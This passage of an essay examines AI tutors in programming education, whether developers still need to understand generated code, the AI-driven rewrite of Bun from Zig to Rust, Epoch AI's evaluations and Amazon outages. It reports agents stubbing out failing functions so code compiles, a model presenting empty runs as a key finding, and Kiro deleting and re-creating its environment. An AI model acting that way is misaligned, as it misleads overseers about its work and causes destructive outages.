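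Only the practice period differed. Some classes had their notes and textbooks. Others also had a standard chat interface to GPT-4, and others had a GPT-4 tutor designed to protect learning. The tutor's instructions contained the correct solution and the mistakes students commonly make, both supplied by teachers, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer. This table, based on an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades:

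| | No AI | Standard chat | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Standard chat lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The hint tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but students learned no more from the tutor than from their textbooks, even though they scored 127% higher in practice.

Copying is the most likely cause of the harm. The students' most common message to the standard chat was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it repeatedly for every problem, only 51% of the answers were correct. If students had been misled by wrong answers, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones the model often got wrong, but there was little sign of this. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students used the model as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems.

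The students didn't notice the effect. Those who used standard chat did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

The experiment can't separate the effect of hints from that of giving the tutor correct solutions. The exam came straight after practice, so it is weak evidence of what students remembered weeks later. Programming students can also find some of their errors by running their code, but the mathematics students had no such way to check their answers.

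### Hint-based tutors in programming courses

Trials in programming have not clearly repeated the result. In *AI literacy over tool design*, Azimi (2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students on a data analysis course to use either any AI tools they liked or a coach that gave up to 25 hints per session but wrote no code. After seven weeks, the two groups had similar assignment scores and had improved by similar amounts on a test of concepts, although students with the coach felt more confident. Some students with the coach used their hints too early, and a few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

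Students in both groups who had set their own rules did better on assignments. Some built a solution before asking AI to check it, and others wrote the logic themselves and left only the syntax to the model. Azimi concludes that these habits matter more than the design of the tool. That may be true, but the students chose their own rules, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference between the tools.

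*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a trial with 54 people. One group had an ordinary assistant, and two had assistants that could not give complete solutions. The group with the AI Cosmos system, one of the two restricted assistants, improved most. The restriction can't explain its lead over the other restricted group, since both had it, but the AI Cosmos system also gave people a place to write, run and debug code.

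Evidence from other courses is mixed too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included study guides and course assistants as well as a Python debugging partner that explained errors without writing graded code, so its positive result doesn't isolate the effect of hints. In a trial summarized by Contractor and Reyes, students with guided or unrestricted AI did about as well on an unaided exam as those with no AI.

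Withholding answers can also drive students away. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 beginners one of four programming assistants, none of which provided complete solutions. The least popular could see the student's code but replied only with questions. Students rated its help with finishing the tasks 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. About 23% of its users turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how well students could later explain a fault they had fixed.

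Mihaylova and colleagues found that students who received longer AI-written hints were less likely to get their next attempt right. This may be because longer hints went to students with more mistakes to fix, so the researchers suggest an experiment that limits hint length.

### Practice at finding faults

Teachers can also set checking as an exercise. They could hand out the faulty bill splitter, with a comment that the shares always add up, and ask students to find a bill for which the comment is false. Teachers have to prepare believable faults and supervise the work, because a current model could find the bill splitter's fault immediately.

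Such exercises would give practice in choosing what to check, the step where participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment most often failed. Those participants improved after feedback on their first solutions, but the experiment had no group without feedback for comparison.

Fowles and colleagues cite research in which teachers and software professionals largely agreed that evaluating generated code is now a core skill. They also describe an introductory course that taught programming with AI and emphasized understanding and explaining code. Its students could trace what a program does, or explain it, as well as students on a traditional course. But the two courses differed in much more than their exercises, so the results can't show how much practice at finding faults would help.

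## Does a person still need to understand the code?

Whether a person still needs to understand the code depends mostly on how well people can check the program without reading it. In May 2026, one engineer had a model rewrite more than half a million lines of code in 11 days and read only part of the result. But he could compare the new program with the old one and run more than a million automatic checks, which few projects can do.

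### Three answers

Kleppmann, who predicted that models would make proofs easy to produce, expects people to stop reading generated code. A developer would state the properties a program must have, and a model would write the program along with a proof that it has them. Developers would then have no more reason to read the code than to read the machine code a compiler produces.

Human checking is weaker than people tend to assume, which supports this view. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed only 39% of the faults that the automatic checks had missed. People also don't read faster when agents write more code, while models and checking tools keep improving. A few years ago, proofs like the ones Claude wrote for 123 libraries would have been impractical for almost everyone.

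Storey argues that teams still need to understand their systems to change them safely, coordinate their work and take responsibility for the results. Developers who write code by hand, even messy code, understand at least part of how it works, but those who accept generated code may not. Teams may not notice this loss, since research she cites found that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when it is wrong. People also need to understand the code in emergencies, when they have to repair what an agent can't, a problem Bainbridge warned about in automated plants. And if agents come to write the software that monitors other agents, people who can't follow that software will have to rely on a model's output to judge whether it works. Bodkin and colleagues proposed their comprehension audits for this kind of risk.

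A third view is that people should understand the design and the main risks but needn't know every line. Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind the 11-day rewrite, worked roughly this way, though he doesn't present it as a rule for everyone. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes settling the rules for the new code in advance, checking that the reviewing agents caught real mistakes, and reading a lot of the code himself. This puts limited attention on the parts of the code where it is likely to matter most. But someone has to guess which parts those are, and a serious fault can be in a line that looked harmless, like the rounding in the bill splitter.

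### How far does the compiler comparison hold?

A compiler translates a language whose rules fix what `order_total > 50` means, so a compiler that treated an order of exactly $50 as a match would be broken. A language model given the instruction "Orders over $50 ship free" has to choose whether to count the $50 before or after vouchers, because the instruction doesn't specify. Making the model's output repeatable wouldn't help, because it would then make the same guess every time.

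Compilers and models also differ in what programmers keep. With a compiler, programmers save and edit the source code, and can discard the machine code because the compiler will produce it again. With a model, they usually keep the generated code and lose the request, so the next change starts from a program that perhaps nobody has read. A team could instead keep a detailed specification and regenerate the program each time, but then anything the specification left open might change between versions, including details that customers rely on.

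Compilers have bugs too, but a compiler applies the same rules to millions of programs, so its users tend to find the bugs, and one fix helps everyone. When a language model interprets one request correctly, that is much weaker evidence that it will interpret the next one correctly.

The comparison works better when the model's input is itself a program, as it was in Sumner's project.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

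Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler would reject or prevent many of those mistakes. Sumner estimated that moving Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

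He instead used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. Two other copies reviewed each change. They were given only the changed lines, without the reasoning behind them, and were instructed to find out why the change was wrong.

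The project had several other checks. The Zig code showed what each piece of Rust should do, and the agents worked through about 16,000 errors reported by Rust's compiler. Most importantly, Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 individual checks. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, and merged the code once they all passed on six platforms.

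Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but has a different meaning. For example, Zig's `assert` checks that something is true, and any function call inside it runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of the released version, along with any call inside it. In one case, where the call did necessary work, the model had copied the form of the source but not its meaning, which a compiler would have followed. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it sometimes failed in the released version but worked in the debugging version.

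The agents also misread plain instructions. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Before this could be fixed, someone had to notice it and know that code that compiles can still be useless. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner has an interest in the project looking good, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. But the new version is in real use. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Willison (2026) supports this, having found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

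Bun's rewrite in Rust shows that a person can responsibly merge a million lines of code without reading them all, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to understand them. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and he kept the Rust close to the Zig so that his team could still maintain it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz concludes that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on the model. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions", meaning tasks where a program can check whether the result is right.

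### Work that is harder to check

Much work has no earlier version to compare it with. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees on any task.

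*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports on an earlier round in October, explains that a model's score is the percentage of the requirements for an employee's work that its output met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

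In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran and produced numbers, so a supervisor had to understand the experiment's design to see that they were meaningless.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary programming. The tasks came from a research office and included graphic design and planning research, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. Models are also becoming able to do more of these tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

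### An outage at Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on a series of outages at Amazon's online store. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

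Amazon disputes this. It says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one user's error spread further than it should have. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the incident reports.

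If Amazon is right, the incident involved no generated code, so reading such code more carefully would not have prevented it. The engineer needed to know enough about the system to doubt the advice. This fits Storey's warning that out-of-date documents leave both people and agents without reliable guidance. It also somewhat supports concentrating on design and risk, since a system that limited the effects of the error would have made the bad advice much less harmful.

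### Can a specification be complete?

Kleppmann's prediction depends on people being able to write down everything that matters. For some programs they nearly can. The main rule for a program that compresses files is that decompressing the result gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x

That rule takes one line, though the code it covers may run to thousands. But a program that returns every file unchanged also satisfies it, so the specification also needs a rule about size. That rule can't require every file to shrink, since that is impossible, so someone has to decide which files matter and how much they should shrink. Limits on time and memory would need their own rules.

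The online shop is harder to specify, because its rules cover vouchers, refunds, gift cards and overseas orders, and the manager keeps changing them. A specification covering all these rules might be almost as long as the program, and people would then have to understand the specification instead. That could still be an improvement, because people can specify what should happen without explaining how. Kleppmann accepts that writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought.

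Storey's view implies that people often don't know what they want until they have worked on the problem. Someone writing a specification for the bill splitter in advance, for example, could easily miss the question of the extra cent. A model could ask about it, which would weaken this objection, but Storey writes that models, at least today, accept incomplete requests and fill the gaps with plausible results.

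### Do the checks fail together?

Even with a good specification, people can stop reading code only if the remaining checks catch enough faults. Suppose three automatic checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if none of the checks can detect a certain kind of fault, which makes up 50 of every 1,000, and each check misses 10% of the rest, about 51 get through. Adding more checks that can't detect that kind won't bring the number below 50.

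A human reader who found 39% of those 51 would miss about 31. So a fairly poor reviewer can still be worth having if they notice things the tools can't. The numbers are only illustrative.

In the Bun project, the author and the reviewers were copies of the same model, Claude. Separate contexts kept the reviewers from simply accepting the author's reasoning, but they may still have shared its misunderstandings of Rust. The tests and the compiler didn't depend on Claude's understanding, so they were better protection against a shared mistake. Different models can also make the same mistake if they read the same outdated wiki.

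### Who answers for the code?

Nobody can sue or fire a language model, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that the agent had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error", because the employee had broader permissions than expected, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the company's recent AI-related outages were "entirely foreseeable".

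It is less clear whether the person responsible for code has to understand it. The shop's owner is responsible for a wrong shipping fee even if she can't read Python, and she can refund the customer. People who expect to stop reading code could argue that a company acts responsibly if it chooses good checks and pays for any damage, as companies already do with software they buy.

A refund may not be enough if a program refuses someone a loan or gives a patient the wrong dose, because the people affected will want to know why it happened and whether it will happen again. A model can offer an explanation, but it may not match the code, so somebody has to be able to check it. That person needs to be able to find the relevant part of the code and follow it, possibly during an outage, even if they haven't read every line beforehand. Developers may find this harder if relying on AI has kept them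 from learning how.
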